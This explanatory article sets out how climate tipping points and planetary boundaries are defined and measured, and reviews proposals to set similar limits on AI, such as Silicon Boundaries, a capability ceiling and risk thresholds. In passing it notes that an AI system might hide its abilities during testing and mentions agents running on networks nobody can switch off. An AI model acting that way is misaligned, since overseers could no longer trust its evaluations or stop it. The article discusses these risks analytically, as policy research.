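# Climate tipping elements and planetary boundaries as models for setting limits on AI

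## What are climate tipping elements and planetary boundaries?

A climate tipping element is a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, a rainforest or an ocean current, that can shift into a different state once warming passes a threshold, called its tipping point. A planetary boundary is a limit that scientists propose for a human pressure on the Earth, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. They set it at the cautious end of the range where dangerous change may begin. Both ideas took their present form in 2008 and 2009, and some of the same researchers worked on both.

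Researchers who study tipping elements try to find the point at which a system will start to change under its own momentum, which physics can determine, at least in principle. Setting planetary boundaries means deciding how much pressure people should allow, which also depends on how much risk they will accept. Several groups have since used these frameworks as models for limits on artificial intelligence, most directly an Oxford group that proposed "Silicon Boundaries" in 2026.

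### The formal definition of a tipping element

Climate science took the phrase "tipping point" from sociology. According to the review *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, sociologists used it to describe small disturbances with disproportionately large outcomes. Timothy Lenton and colleagues gave it a technical meaning for the Earth in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (2008).

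Their definition begins with size: a tipping element is at least subcontinental, on the order of 1,000 kilometres across. The influences that drive it must combine into one measurable quantity, the control variable, written ρ (rho). For an ice sheet this could be the average temperature. The control variable has a critical value, ρ_crit, and the test is to compare two futures, one with the control variable exactly at the critical value and one with it slightly above. In slightly simplified notation, the system has a tipping point if

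|F(ρ_crit + δρ; T) − F(ρ_crit; T)| ≥ F̂ > 0

F is the feature of the system that matters, such as the volume of ice. T is the time that passes before F is measured, δρ is a small push beyond the critical value, and F̂ is the smallest difference in F that counts as a change in kind. The inequality holds when the small push, given enough time, leaves the system in a markedly different condition. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), restated the definition with a push of about 0.2°C, which is within natural variability. They noted that the 2008 version requires a change significantly larger than the system's normal fluctuations. The inequality does not require the change to be fast or irreversible.

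Many systems could pass that test, so Lenton's group added three conditions to select those relevant to policy. Human decisions over roughly the next century must be able to determine whether the system reaches its critical value. The resulting change must appear within an "ethical time horizon" of about 1,000 years. The system must also matter to how the whole Earth system works, to the welfare of many people, or as a unique feature of the living world.

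The group used the published literature and an international workshop to identify nine tipping elements: Arctic summer sea ice, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic overturning circulation (the current system that carries warm water north), El Niño, the Indian summer monsoon, the West African monsoon with the Sahel, the Amazon rainforest and the boreal forest.

They estimated the likelihood of tipping through expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities when data cannot supply them. Elmar Kriegler and colleagues published the full results in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009). They asked 43 scientists about five of the systems and let them answer with intervals instead of single numbers. The answers varied a lot, but the group still derived a conservative lower bound of 16% for the chance of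 triggering at least one of the five if the world warmed by 2 to 4°C above its level in 2000, and of 56% if it warmed by more.

### How feedback produces a threshold: the Greenland ice sheet

The surface of the Greenland ice sheet is high up, where the air is cold. When warming melts some of the ice, the surface sinks into warmer air, so the ice melts faster and the surface sinks further.

Most feedbacks of this kind amplify a change by only a limited amount. If each metre of lowering led to another half metre, for example, the total would be 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to two metres, twice the original change. If each metre led to another full metre or more, the total would have no limit, and the ice would keep shrinking even after the warming stopped. The tipping point is the level of warming at which the feedback becomes strong enough to overcome whatever was keeping the ice sheet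 stable.

Loss of Arctic summer sea ice also leads to more loss, because open water absorbs more sunlight than ice does. But Armstrong McKay and colleagues concluded that the ice has declined roughly in line with cumulative emissions, and that this feedback alone is too weak to sustain the loss if warming stopped. They call such cases "threshold-free" feedbacks.

Crossing a tipping point is easier than reversing the change it causes. Greenland becomes fully covered in ice only when global temperature is less than about 0.3 to 0.5°C above pre-industrial levels, but an existing ice sheet can survive well above that. Cooling the planet to just below the tipping point would therefore not rebuild a lost ice sheet. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

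The critical temperature for the Greenland ice sheet is harder to determine than the theory suggests. One modelling study put it at 1.6°C (with a range of 0.8 to 3.2°C), another at 1.5°C and a third at 2.7°C. A fourth, which coupled the ice sheet to a model of the atmosphere, found no threshold for collapse, though some of the loss became irreversible at around 2 to 2.5°C. Geological evidence suggests that the sheet probably collapsed during one long interglacial that was more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Armstrong McKay's group drew on this evidence to estimate a threshold of about 1.5°C, with a range of 0.8 to 3.0°C. The melting would take around 10,000 years, or as little as 1,000 if temperatures went far past the threshold.

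### The 2022 reassessment

By the time of this second survey, climate scientists were using "tipping point" in several inconsistent ways, and some doubt that the phrase helps public debate. Armstrong McKay and colleagues kept the 2008 definition as their basis but focused on the mechanism. They define a tipping point as occurring when change in part of the climate system becomes self-perpetuating beyond a warming threshold and has substantial, widespread effects. This excludes systems that respond steeply to warming without the change becoming self-perpetuating. They also extended the ethical time horizon from about 1,000 to about 10,000 years, so an ice sheet qualifies even if it takes millennia to disappear.

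To apply the definition, they reviewed the literature published since 2008, including reconstructions of past climates, observations and model runs, and made a long list of candidates. For each one, they recorded the evidence for self-perpetuation, the temperature threshold, reversibility, speed and impact. They used what they call "subjective expert judgment" to give each threshold a central estimate, a minimum, a maximum and a confidence rating.

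Sixteen elements survived. Nine are "core" elements, which affect how the whole Earth system operates:

- the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets
- the low-lying basins of East Antarctica, and separately the main East Antarctic ice sheet
- Arctic winter sea ice
- the boreal permafrost (permanently frozen ground), which could collapse
- the Amazon rainforest
- the Atlantic overturning circulation, and separately the sinking of surface water in the Labrador and Irminger Seas

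The other seven are "regional impact" elements, which matter for human welfare or for their own sake. They are low-latitude coral reefs, abrupt permafrost thaw, Barents Sea ice, mountain glaciers, the Sahel, and the southern and northern edges of the boreal forest. Three of the original nine elements were dropped because Arctic summer sea ice lacked a threshold, El Niño lacked a clear point at which change becomes self-perpetuating, and the evidence on the Indian monsoon was too limited.

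Four of the estimates give an idea of the spread. Temperatures are global warming above the pre-industrial level.

| Tipping element | Central estimate | Range | Confidence in the threshold | Time to unfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barents Sea ice | 1.6°C | 1.5–1.7°C | Low | About 25 years |
| Low-latitude coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C | High | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | High | About 10,000 years |
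| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C | Low | About 50 years |

A narrow range can rest on little evidence. The figure for Barents Sea ice looks precise because it comes from two climate models that happen to agree, and the group gave it low confidence. Two models of the older generation produced a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, between 1.4 and 2.5°C, while the rest produced a gradual decline. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, has judged that such models generally make the circulation too stable.

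More research has not reliably narrowed the ranges either. The 2008 estimate for the Atlantic circulation was 3.5 to 5.5°C, and by 2022 the range was much wider. The estimate for the West Antarctic ice sheet was also 3.5 to 5.5°C in 2008 but is now 1 to 3°C, so the old and new ranges do not overlap. A limit set at the bottom of the old range to be safe would have been too high.

The 1.5°C in the 2022 paper's title is the more ambitious of the two temperature goals in the Paris climate agreement. In the paper, a tipping point is "possible" once warming exceeds its minimum estimate and "likely" once warming exceeds its central estimate, so "likely" marks a position in the range, not a calculated probability. Five tipping points were already possible at the 1.1°C of warming the world had then reached. Four have central estimates of about 1.5°C: those for the two ice sheets, the coral reefs and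 abrupt permafrost thaw. Between 1.5°C and just under 2°C, six tipping points become likely and another four become possible.

The group concluded that minimizing the risk would have required limiting warming to about 1°C, a level the world had already passed. It treated each element separately, although it expected interactions to lower the thresholds overall. However, a slow element such as an ice sheet might survive a temporary overshoot if temperatures fell back below 1.5°C in time, probably within decades.

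### Setting a planetary boundary

In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and 27 colleagues (2009) wanted to set limits for all the important ways in which people are changing the planet, including warming. Their treatment of carbon dioxide shows the method best, because they had the most evidence on climate.

They first chose a process, in this case climate change. A process qualified if human pressure could push it into unacceptable global change on a time scale that today's decisions can still influence. They found nine such processes. Besides climate change, these are ocean acidification, the thinning of the ozone layer, disruption of the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, freshwater use, the conversion of land to crops, biodiversity loss, aerosols (fine particles in the air) and chemical pollution.

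The next step was to choose a control variable that applied across the whole process, tracked it robustly and had reliable data. The two control variables for climate were the concentration of carbon dioxide, in parts per million (ppm), and radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance since pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre.

A limit also needs a baseline, a state of the planet that counts as acceptable. Rockström's group chose the Holocene, the relatively stable period of about 10,000 years since the last ice age. The choice is a value judgement, but there is an obvious argument for it, since farming and complex societies developed during the Holocene and people have built their economies around its climate.

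They then looked for the zone of uncertainty, the range of the control variable in which the danger is thought to rise but nobody can say exactly where. The main evidence came from the last 65 million years, during which carbon dioxide fell and the planet cooled. The record suggests that the Earth stayed largely free of ice until the concentration dropped to about 450 ppm, give or take 100, so raising it through 350 to 550 ppm risks the eventual loss of some of the large polar ice sheets. The researchers acknowledged that hysteresis weakens this argument, because existing ice may outlast the conditions it needed to form. Two other considerations favoured caution. Standard climate models gave about 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but one estimate that included slow responses, such as shrinking ice sheets, gave about 6°C. Glaciers, sea ice and coral were also already changing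 at the carbon dioxide concentration of the time.

Finally, they put the boundary at the safe end of the zone, at 350 ppm of carbon dioxide. They set the boundary for radiative forcing at 1 watt per square metre, with a zone running up to 1.5. In 2009 the air already held about 387 ppm and the forcing was about 1.6, so humanity had crossed the climate boundary before anyone proposed it. They judged that it had also crossed the boundaries for biodiversity loss and nitrogen. The "safe operating space" is the set of conditions in which no boundary is crossed.

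### A boundary is not a tipping point

The 350 ppm boundary for carbon dioxide is a chosen limit, not a point at which the climate suddenly changes. Rockström and colleagues distinguish thresholds, which exist whatever people want, from boundaries, which are "human-determined values" set at a distance from thresholds that people consider safe. How large that distance should be depends on how much risk the world will accept and how well its societies could cope, so two groups could agree on the facts about the ice sheets and still defend different boundaries.

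Ocean acidification shows the gap between a planetary boundary and a threshold clearly, because the chemical threshold is well defined. Corals and many molluscs build their skeletons and shells from aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate, and unprotected aragonite starts to dissolve when its saturation in seawater falls below 1. The proposed boundary is far higher, at 80% of the pre-industrial average of 3.44, or about 2.75. This value was meant to protect polar waters, which will reach the dangerous level first, and to keep conditions adequate for most corals. Its proposers described it as subjective.

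Some of the nine processes have no known global threshold. For example, nobody has found a share of the land surface under crops beyond which the planet shifts into another state. The group still proposed a boundary of 15%, with a zone of uncertainty up to 20%, and also proposed boundaries for freshwater use, nitrogen and biodiversity. It argued that lakes, forests and savannahs have thresholds of their own, and that if enough of them tip in enough places, the combined effect becomes a global problem. It also argued that clearing land weakens the planet's capacity to store carbon, which makes the climate more likely to cross a threshold. Critics have disputed whether such a boundary has the same standing as one tied to a real threshold.

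The ozone boundary is a more surprising member of this group. The authors called the Antarctic ozone hole a "textbook example" of a threshold, which people crossed without expecting it. Yet they based the boundary on ozone outside the polar regions, where they saw no clear threshold, because thinning there would harm far more people and ecosystems. They allowed a loss of less than 5%.

Not all of the supposed thresholds have lasted. In 2009 the planetary boundaries group gave the rapid retreat of Arctic sea ice as its first example of a threshold. In 2022 Armstrong McKay's team, which included Rockström and Lenton, removed Arctic summer sea ice from the list of tipping elements.

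### Where the boundaries stand now

Katherine Richardson and colleagues quantified all nine boundaries for the first time in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (2023) and found that six had been crossed. The 2025 edition of the *Planetary Health Check*, an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, added a seventh, ocean acidification. The count is still seven in the current edition, Caesar and Rockström's *Planetary Health Check 2026*, published in September. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reported that climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and "novel entities" (such as synthetic chemicals and plastics) are in the high-risk zone, beyond the zone of uncertainty. Land, freshwater and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Ozone and aerosols remain within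 their boundaries worldwide, although aerosols exceed safe levels in some regions, such as South Asia, and the recovery of the ozone layer has slowed.

The two control variables for climate now indicate different levels of risk. Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), a companion to the assessment, puts carbon dioxide at 426 ppm and radiative forcing at 3.1 watts per square metre. The high-risk line for carbon dioxide has dropped from 550 to 450 ppm since 2009, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*, but the concentration is still below it. Radiative forcing is twice the upper end of its original zone and puts climate change in the high-risk category.

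Scientists have also revised the boundaries themselves. The 2009 boundary for land limited the area under crops, whereas the current one tracks how much forest is left. For ocean acidification, the 2026 reading is 2.85, which is still above the original minimum of about 2.75. That minimum must have been raised since, so the seventh crossing reflects a stricter limit as well as a more acidic ocean. Under the 2009 method, each boundary's position also assumes that none of the others has been crossed. Seven now have been, so the published values may be too generous.

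Coral reefs are the tipping element closest to tipping. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, from a large international team led by Lenton, concluded that warm-water reefs are already passing their tipping point. It estimated that point at 1.2°C of warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C, when the world had warmed by about 1.4°C. The central estimate in the 2022 survey was 1.5°C, so the conclusion rests partly on a lower threshold. The damage to reefs is clear whichever estimate is used. Between January 2023 and September 2025, heat severe enough to cause bleaching affected about 84% of the world's reef area, according to a summary of the 2026 assessment in We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

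## Who has proposed similar limits for AI, and what do they propose?

The proposal that follows planetary boundaries most closely is *Silicon Boundaries*, published in March 2026 by Jakob Thomä and Ben Caldecott. *Silicon Boundaries* argues that societies have limits, as the planet does, and that AI could push societies past them. Thomä co-founded Theia Finance Labs, a research organisation in Berlin, and Caldecott directs the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group at the University of Oxford. Both are finance specialists who have spent their careers translating environmental limits into terms that banks and investors can use.

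The SAFE AI Foundation, a US organisation, has proposed a ceiling on how capable an AI system may become. Several other authors start from the planetary boundaries and ask how much pressure AI adds. They use similar vocabulary to Thomä and Caldecott, but they mainly want to protect the planet, whereas Thomä and Caldecott mainly want to protect society.

### What a Silicon Boundary is

Thomä and Caldecott define Silicon Boundaries as thresholds at which the contribution of AI and related technologies to societal instability outweighs their benefits. The related technologies include social media, screen use, robotics and quantum computing. They write that crossing a boundary "can trigger non-linear change and, in some cases, irreversible tipping points".

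The definition rests on an idea of what a society needs to function. In the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's press release for the launch, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Caldecott listed these needs as trust between people, institutions that work, an economy open to broad participation, and enough physical and mental health for people to take part in civic and economic life.

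The framework has nine categories: information integrity, social cohesion, political stability, economic participation, physical and mental health, safety and security, financial stability, rights and dignity, and environmental sustainability. Each contains several boundaries. Economic participation, for example, includes one on algorithmic wage-setting and surveillance, and health includes one on addictive design and compulsive use. Information integrity includes one on AI agents that pose as people in such numbers that nobody can assume they are dealing with a human.

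The March report from the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* project had "over thirty" individual boundaries. The project's page now lists 45, though the framework is still at version 0.1. The group is still working on thresholds for these boundaries and has not published any yet. One diagram in the report gives a limit of 1.5°C for global warming, but on the AI side it has "???" where the limit would be for screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power.

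For now, the 45 boundaries are a list of harms. Some could become measurable limits, such as hours of screen time. Others are harder to quantify, such as autonomous weapons and AI agents running on networks that nobody can switch off, and a government would be more likely to ban these than to set a safe amount.

### The Silicon Bubble

The financial half of the proposal comes from an argument about fossil fuels popularized by the think tank Carbon Tracker. By its figures, the world could emit 886 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 and still keep warming to 2°C, and 565 billion tonnes of that remained from 2011. Burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would emit several times that amount. If governments kept to the limit, companies could never burn most of their reserves, and investors who had paid for them would lose money. Carbon Tracker called the overvaluation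 a "carbon bubble" and the unusable reserves "stranded assets".

Thomä and Caldecott compare planned compute, the computing power that companies intend to build and use, to fossil fuel reserves, and the amount of compute that society can absorb to the carbon budget. They call any excess the "Silicon Bubble". They cite a Morgan Stanley estimate of $2.9 trillion in spending on data centres between 2025 and 2028, and calculate that markets expect technology companies to capture more than two-thirds of all growth in stock market earnings over five years.

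The size of the carbon bubble, though, can be estimated by subtracting the carbon budget from the emissions that fossil fuel reserves would produce if burned. Warming rises roughly in line with total emissions, so a temperature limit can be converted into a budget in tonnes. Nobody has a similar way to convert social stability into a limit on computing power, so nobody can say whether the Silicon Bubble is large, small or absent. Whether or not a boundary exists, investments in AI will lose value if voters, courts or regulators turn against it. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group argues that investors have no systematic way to think about this risk.

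The scenarios also come from climate finance. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, sorts climate futures by physical risk (the damage from warming) and transition risk (the losses from moving away from fossil fuels). Thomä and Caldecott replace physical risk with societal risk, the chance that AI pushes society past its boundaries, and redefine transition risk as the chance that AI investments lose value.

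| Scenario | Transition risk | Societal risk | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldilocks | Low | Low | AI does some harm, but its benefits more than make up for it, and technology shares go through ordinary cycles |
| Luddite | High | Low | Regulation, consumer backlash and poor economics hold AI back, at the technology sector's expense |
| Gilded Cage | Low | High | AI spreads without constraint and does serious harm, but technology contains the political fallout, leaving a two-tier economy |
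| Icarus | High | High | AI spreads without constraint, social systems break down, and the promised benefits and profits fail to appear |

The Icarus scenario matters most for investors who see regulation as the main threat to their returns, because in it they lose money without regulation. The paper expresses hope for Goldilocks but says it is unreasonable to assume it will happen without collective effort.

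Their figures for the possible damage are rough. They put mental health costs at about 2% of US GDP and think this could double in a pessimistic scenario. But the figure appears to cover mental illness from every cause, and setting a Silicon Boundary for health would require establishing how much of that cost is due to technology.

### How the authors say AI differs from carbon

The thresholds can change, which Thomä called the "crucial difference" from planetary boundaries. They depend on how people deploy the technology, what safeguards exist, how society responds and what alternatives are available. Stronger regulation, digital literacy, robust institutions and attractive offline activities move a boundary outwards, so that society can absorb more AI. Weak institutions and products that deliberately exploit people's vulnerabilities move it closer. One country could therefore cross a boundary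 while another that uses the same amount of AI does not.

Society can therefore stay safe either by constraining compute or by using technology and better institutions to raise the limit. Raising the limit is hardly possible for carbon dioxide, because regulation can't change the temperature at which ice melts.

Thomä gave 1.5°C and 2°C as examples of "relatively clear physical thresholds", which slightly overstates the contrast with AI. Governments negotiated both figures as goals, and the thresholds for the ice sheets are far from clear. But physical thresholds stay fixed even when scientists cannot find them, whereas the thresholds for AI may move.

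The effect of compute also depends on its use. Thomä and Caldecott suggest it may make sense to limit compute for personal consumption while expanding it for healthcare. A single cap on total computing power would then be too crude. They accept that the evidence is unsettled and comes mainly from social science, but argue that the stakes are too high to wait.

Finally, AI has large benefits, which the authors acknowledge throughout. The project's page now shows the safe operating space as a band with a lower edge as well as an upper one, because using too little AI has downsides too. These include forgone benefits and "stranded capital built for greater use". Including stranded capital is odd, because if investors build more data centres, society has to use more AI to keep them from being stranded. Overbuilding would therefore raise the lower edge even if nobody needed the extra AI. Lost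 investments are a real cost, but they are weak evidence of what a society needs to function.

### Break-even points and tipping points

The level at which total harm overtakes total benefit is a break-even point, which need not be a tipping point. Suppose that each unit of AI use brings 10 units of benefit, while the harm from instability equals the square of the amount used. Benefit exceeds harm until use reaches 10, where both equal 100, so a Silicon Boundary would lie there. But harm grows smoothly before and after that point, and if people cut their use back to 9, they are better off than they were at 10.

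The break-even point is also too high to be a cautious limit, because a planetary boundary is supposed to stop people before the danger begins. This imaginary society does best at a use of 5, where benefits exceed harm by the widest margin. Each further increase in use reduces the net benefit, which falls to zero at the boundary.

Thomä and Caldecott write about the level at which "aggregate costs" outweigh the benefits, which suggests that their definition refers to the total amount of AI rather than the next unit. Applying it to the next unit would put the boundary at 5, which would mark the best amount of AI to use, whether or not society was near instability.

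A real tipping point could also lie well below break-even, and the damage, like the melting of an ice sheet, could come long after people had crossed it. Suppose that a loss of public trust became self-sustaining when use reached 4 but took twenty years to show. When people crossed that point, they would see 40 units of benefit against 16 of harm, and a rule based on break-even would give no warning. Counting the future harm would solve the problem, but only if people already knew where the tipping point was.

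With 45 boundaries, it also matters which benefits are weighed against which harms. If every benefit of AI counts against every harm, a few medical breakthroughs could outweigh a great deal of loneliness, and many of the limits would never apply. If benefits count only against harms in the same category, someone has to decide which benefits to weigh against, say, the exploitation of people through deepfakes.

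Other wordings in the report and at its launch avoid some of these problems. One of the report's assumptions is that a Silicon Boundary is the point at which the scale and nature of compute lead people to cross a "societal boundary", one of the safe limits that protect public goods such as welfare and civil liberties. At the launch, Caldecott called it the point at which AI "begins to erode" one of society's preconditions and, in his next sentence, the threshold where costs start to outweigh benefits. These can be very different points, since erosion may begin long before the costs exceed the benefits.

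The erosion wording is better because it sets an earlier limit and is closer to the planetary boundaries method, which starts from the conditions people want to preserve. For example, the 350 ppm boundary for carbon dioxide does not account for the benefits of burning coal.

Thomä and Caldecott's framework could allow for a genuine tipping point, though they do not develop the idea. They argue that boundaries move closer when institutions weaken. If crossing a boundary itself weakened institutions, the same amount of AI would then lie further beyond the limit and do more damage, which would weaken institutions again. The Greenland feedback works in the same way. Thomä and Caldecott do not estimate whether the AI feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself.

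Their examples mostly describe how large a harm could be. For instance, they write that loneliness raises the risk of death by 26%, as much as smoking 15 cigarettes a day, so a tipping point could do as much damage as turning most people into chain smokers. That would be a disaster, but the comparison does not show that loneliness reinforces itself once it passes some level.

### The SAFE AI Operating Point

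The SAFE AI Foundation's limit applies to AI systems themselves, however much or little society uses them. Its SAFE AI Operating Point, which it set out in a technical report in August 2026, is an upper bound on capability and autonomy beyond which people could no longer keep effective control. In a companion paper the following month, Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, expressed it as a "Capability Boundary":

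C ≤ C_max

C is a system's capability, and C_max is the highest capability that anyone may build or deploy. A system above C_max should not exist, however tightly its owner restricts access.

Below the ceiling, Toh and Jain add a rule about who may use a system. They write the breadth of access as X, which runs from 0, when nobody has access, to 1, when anyone can download the system anonymously. The rule is

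X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

where B is the widest access allowed. A stands for autonomy, D for how serious the consequences could be in the field where the system works, and S for its intended use and demonstrated safety. B never increases as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and it never decreases as demonstrated safety improves. At C_max it reaches zero. Toh and Jain also give a version based on risk, in which B is the widest access that keeps the expected harm within a tolerance set by a regulator.

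They base the ceiling on human control and do not present it as a version of planetary boundaries. Even so, loss of control is a more plausible tipping point than the point where harms equal benefits, because people who lose control of a system may be unable to regain it.

The formula does not yet set a usable limit. Toh and Jain give C_max no value or unit, and they describe their curves as "illustrative, not measured". Their axes are ordinal, so they rank systems without showing the distance between them, and a safety margin can't be set without a measure of distance. If C_max is the point at which control fails, the inequality also allows developers to build right up to it, although the foundation advises staying below it. The inequality caps only capability. The Operating Point is also supposed to limit autonomy, but autonomy enters only through the rule on access.

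In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended sorting AI systems into tiers by autonomy, generality and intelligence, with stricter standards for higher tiers. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits would change as confidence in safety improves, but OpenAI left the exact threshold open.

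### Limits on AI's load on the Earth

Data centres use electricity and water, and making chips takes minerals and energy, so AI adds to pressures that the nine planetary boundaries already cover. Limiting this load requires deciding AI's share of the existing boundaries, as it would for aviation or cement, rather than creating a new kind of boundary.

In *Earth Is the Training Distribution*, Pharand-Deschênes proposes making that decision explicit. His "Safe Operating Space for Computation" would set hard limits on the total resources AI uses, based on the remaining carbon budget and the boundaries for fresh water, synthetic substances and the biosphere. Companies would first have to disclose the emissions and water use of each model and facility. Budgets for training and running AI would then depend on national and sectoral shares of the carbon that the world can still emit. He puts that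 total at about 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, or roughly three years of current emissions. Governments would argue fiercely over the shares, but they would have a specific total to divide, which Silicon Boundaries do not yet provide.

The two kinds of limit overlap because environmental sustainability is one of the nine categories of Silicon Boundaries. Thomä and Caldecott expect digital services to have a small global effect, adding less than 0.1°C of warming, but they think local effects on water, pollution and electricity prices could be significant.

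Much of the other work in this area sets principles but no numbers. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025) ask that AI promote the planet's stability, and place systems on a spectrum from strong alignment to strong misalignment. Their criteria are sustainable production and consumption, fair access to AI without concentrations of power, and social cohesion. They worry less about data centres than about AI increasing consumption by making goods cheaper. They value trust and cohesion because societies need both to protect the planet, whereas Thomä and Caldecott treat a stable society as the goal.

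Pérez-Ortiz (2026) argues in *Position* for "planet-centred AI", a design philosophy in which developers treat ecological limits as constraints from the start. Developers would map the wider system a model will affect and plan in advance how to modify or withdraw the model. In Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds* (2025), a joint statement for that year's AI summit in Paris, more than 90 organisations had already asked for AI to be compatible with planetary boundaries.

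Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose AI and the heat it gives off as a tenth planetary boundary and warn that the world will cross a critical threshold in about 6.5 years. They start from the 0.3°C of warming that they say remains before 1.5°C. Multiplying this by the heat needed to warm the Earth by one degree, 4.76 × 10²³ joules, gives about 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently gains about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so it would gain that much heat in about 6.5 years.

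That calculation has no term for AI. The yearly gain is the whole planet's energy imbalance, which comes mainly from greenhouse gases. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor", so the countdown would hardly change if every data centre stopped giving off heat.

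## Can a safe limit for AI be worked out the way a planetary boundary is?

The planetary boundaries method needs something to measure, a baseline, evidence of past shifts, a zone of uncertainty, and a decision to set the limit at the safe end of that zone. Several things about AI can be measured, and people can always decide to be cautious. But AI has no baseline comparable to the Holocene and no long record of past shifts, so anyone who draws a zone of uncertainty for it is mostly guessing at the edges.

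Governments and companies use or are considering limits on the computing power that goes into a model, on what the model can do, and on the risk it creates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how these limits relate to each other, and much of the later work builds on its distinctions.

### Choosing what to measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk and places stricter duties on their developers. Compute is a convenient control variable because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training. But Koessler and colleagues call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models to examine more closely.

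Compute is also an unstable measure, because a given amount of it produces a more capable model as methods improve. A given concentration of carbon dioxide, by contrast, has much the same warming effect in any year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents. The price of computing itself fell much more slowly, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the drop.

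These are the costs of running models, not of training them, so they are only indirect evidence that a training limit drifts. The rate is also disputed. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted price index for AI services and found that prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models process much more text to reach an answer. A training limit also fails to count the computing that a model uses after training to reach better answers.

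Suppose the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, a model with the same abilities would take about 10²⁴ two years later, well below the EU's line. Regulators could lower the line, but they would need another measure to decide how far.

The obvious candidate for a limit is a model's capability. Developers' safety frameworks already contain capability thresholds, which might, for example, require stronger safeguards once a model can give serious help with building a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

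In practice, AI companies' safety frameworks are often worded too loosely to work as limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. The scores reflect what companies have written down, and their actual practice may be better or worse. Measurement is also a problem because an AI system, unlike an ice sheet, might hide what it can do during a test.

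A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm must be before it is unacceptable. For example, a regulator could require that a system add no more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Like a planetary boundary, the British rule has a safe level and a high-risk level with a range between them.

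AI probably cannot copy these industries. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* is an account of an expert discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. In a section headed "Beware the analogy", it reports that participants noted that frontier AI keeps changing, has a short record of incidents and serves so many purposes that its risks are hard to estimate. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The objection is fair, but nuclear engineers could estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which they could test separately. Nobody can yet divide an AI system into parts whose failure rates predict how the whole will behave, let alone how criminals will use it.

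Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or, with more legitimacy, a regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how a capability could lead to harm and estimate the level at which the risk would become too high. Developers test their models against that level. This is close to the planetary boundaries method because it combines a value judgement about risk with something people can measure. Physics supplies much of the link between the measurement and the risk for climate, but AI developers need a risk model for this, and nobody can yet rely on one. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

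### The missing baseline and the missing record

Societies have had no period as stable as the Holocene climate, and they were already changing quickly before AI arrived.

The usual substitute for a calculated limit is a comparison. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, advise developers to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial against an appropriate "base case". If each new model is compared only with models already on the market, the baseline rises with every release. Ten releases that each add 10% to the existing risk would all look modest, but together they would multiply it by about 2.6. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

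A fixed baseline, such as the risk of a biological attack without help from AI, would prevent this. But the baseline would become harder to estimate as fewer people worked without AI.

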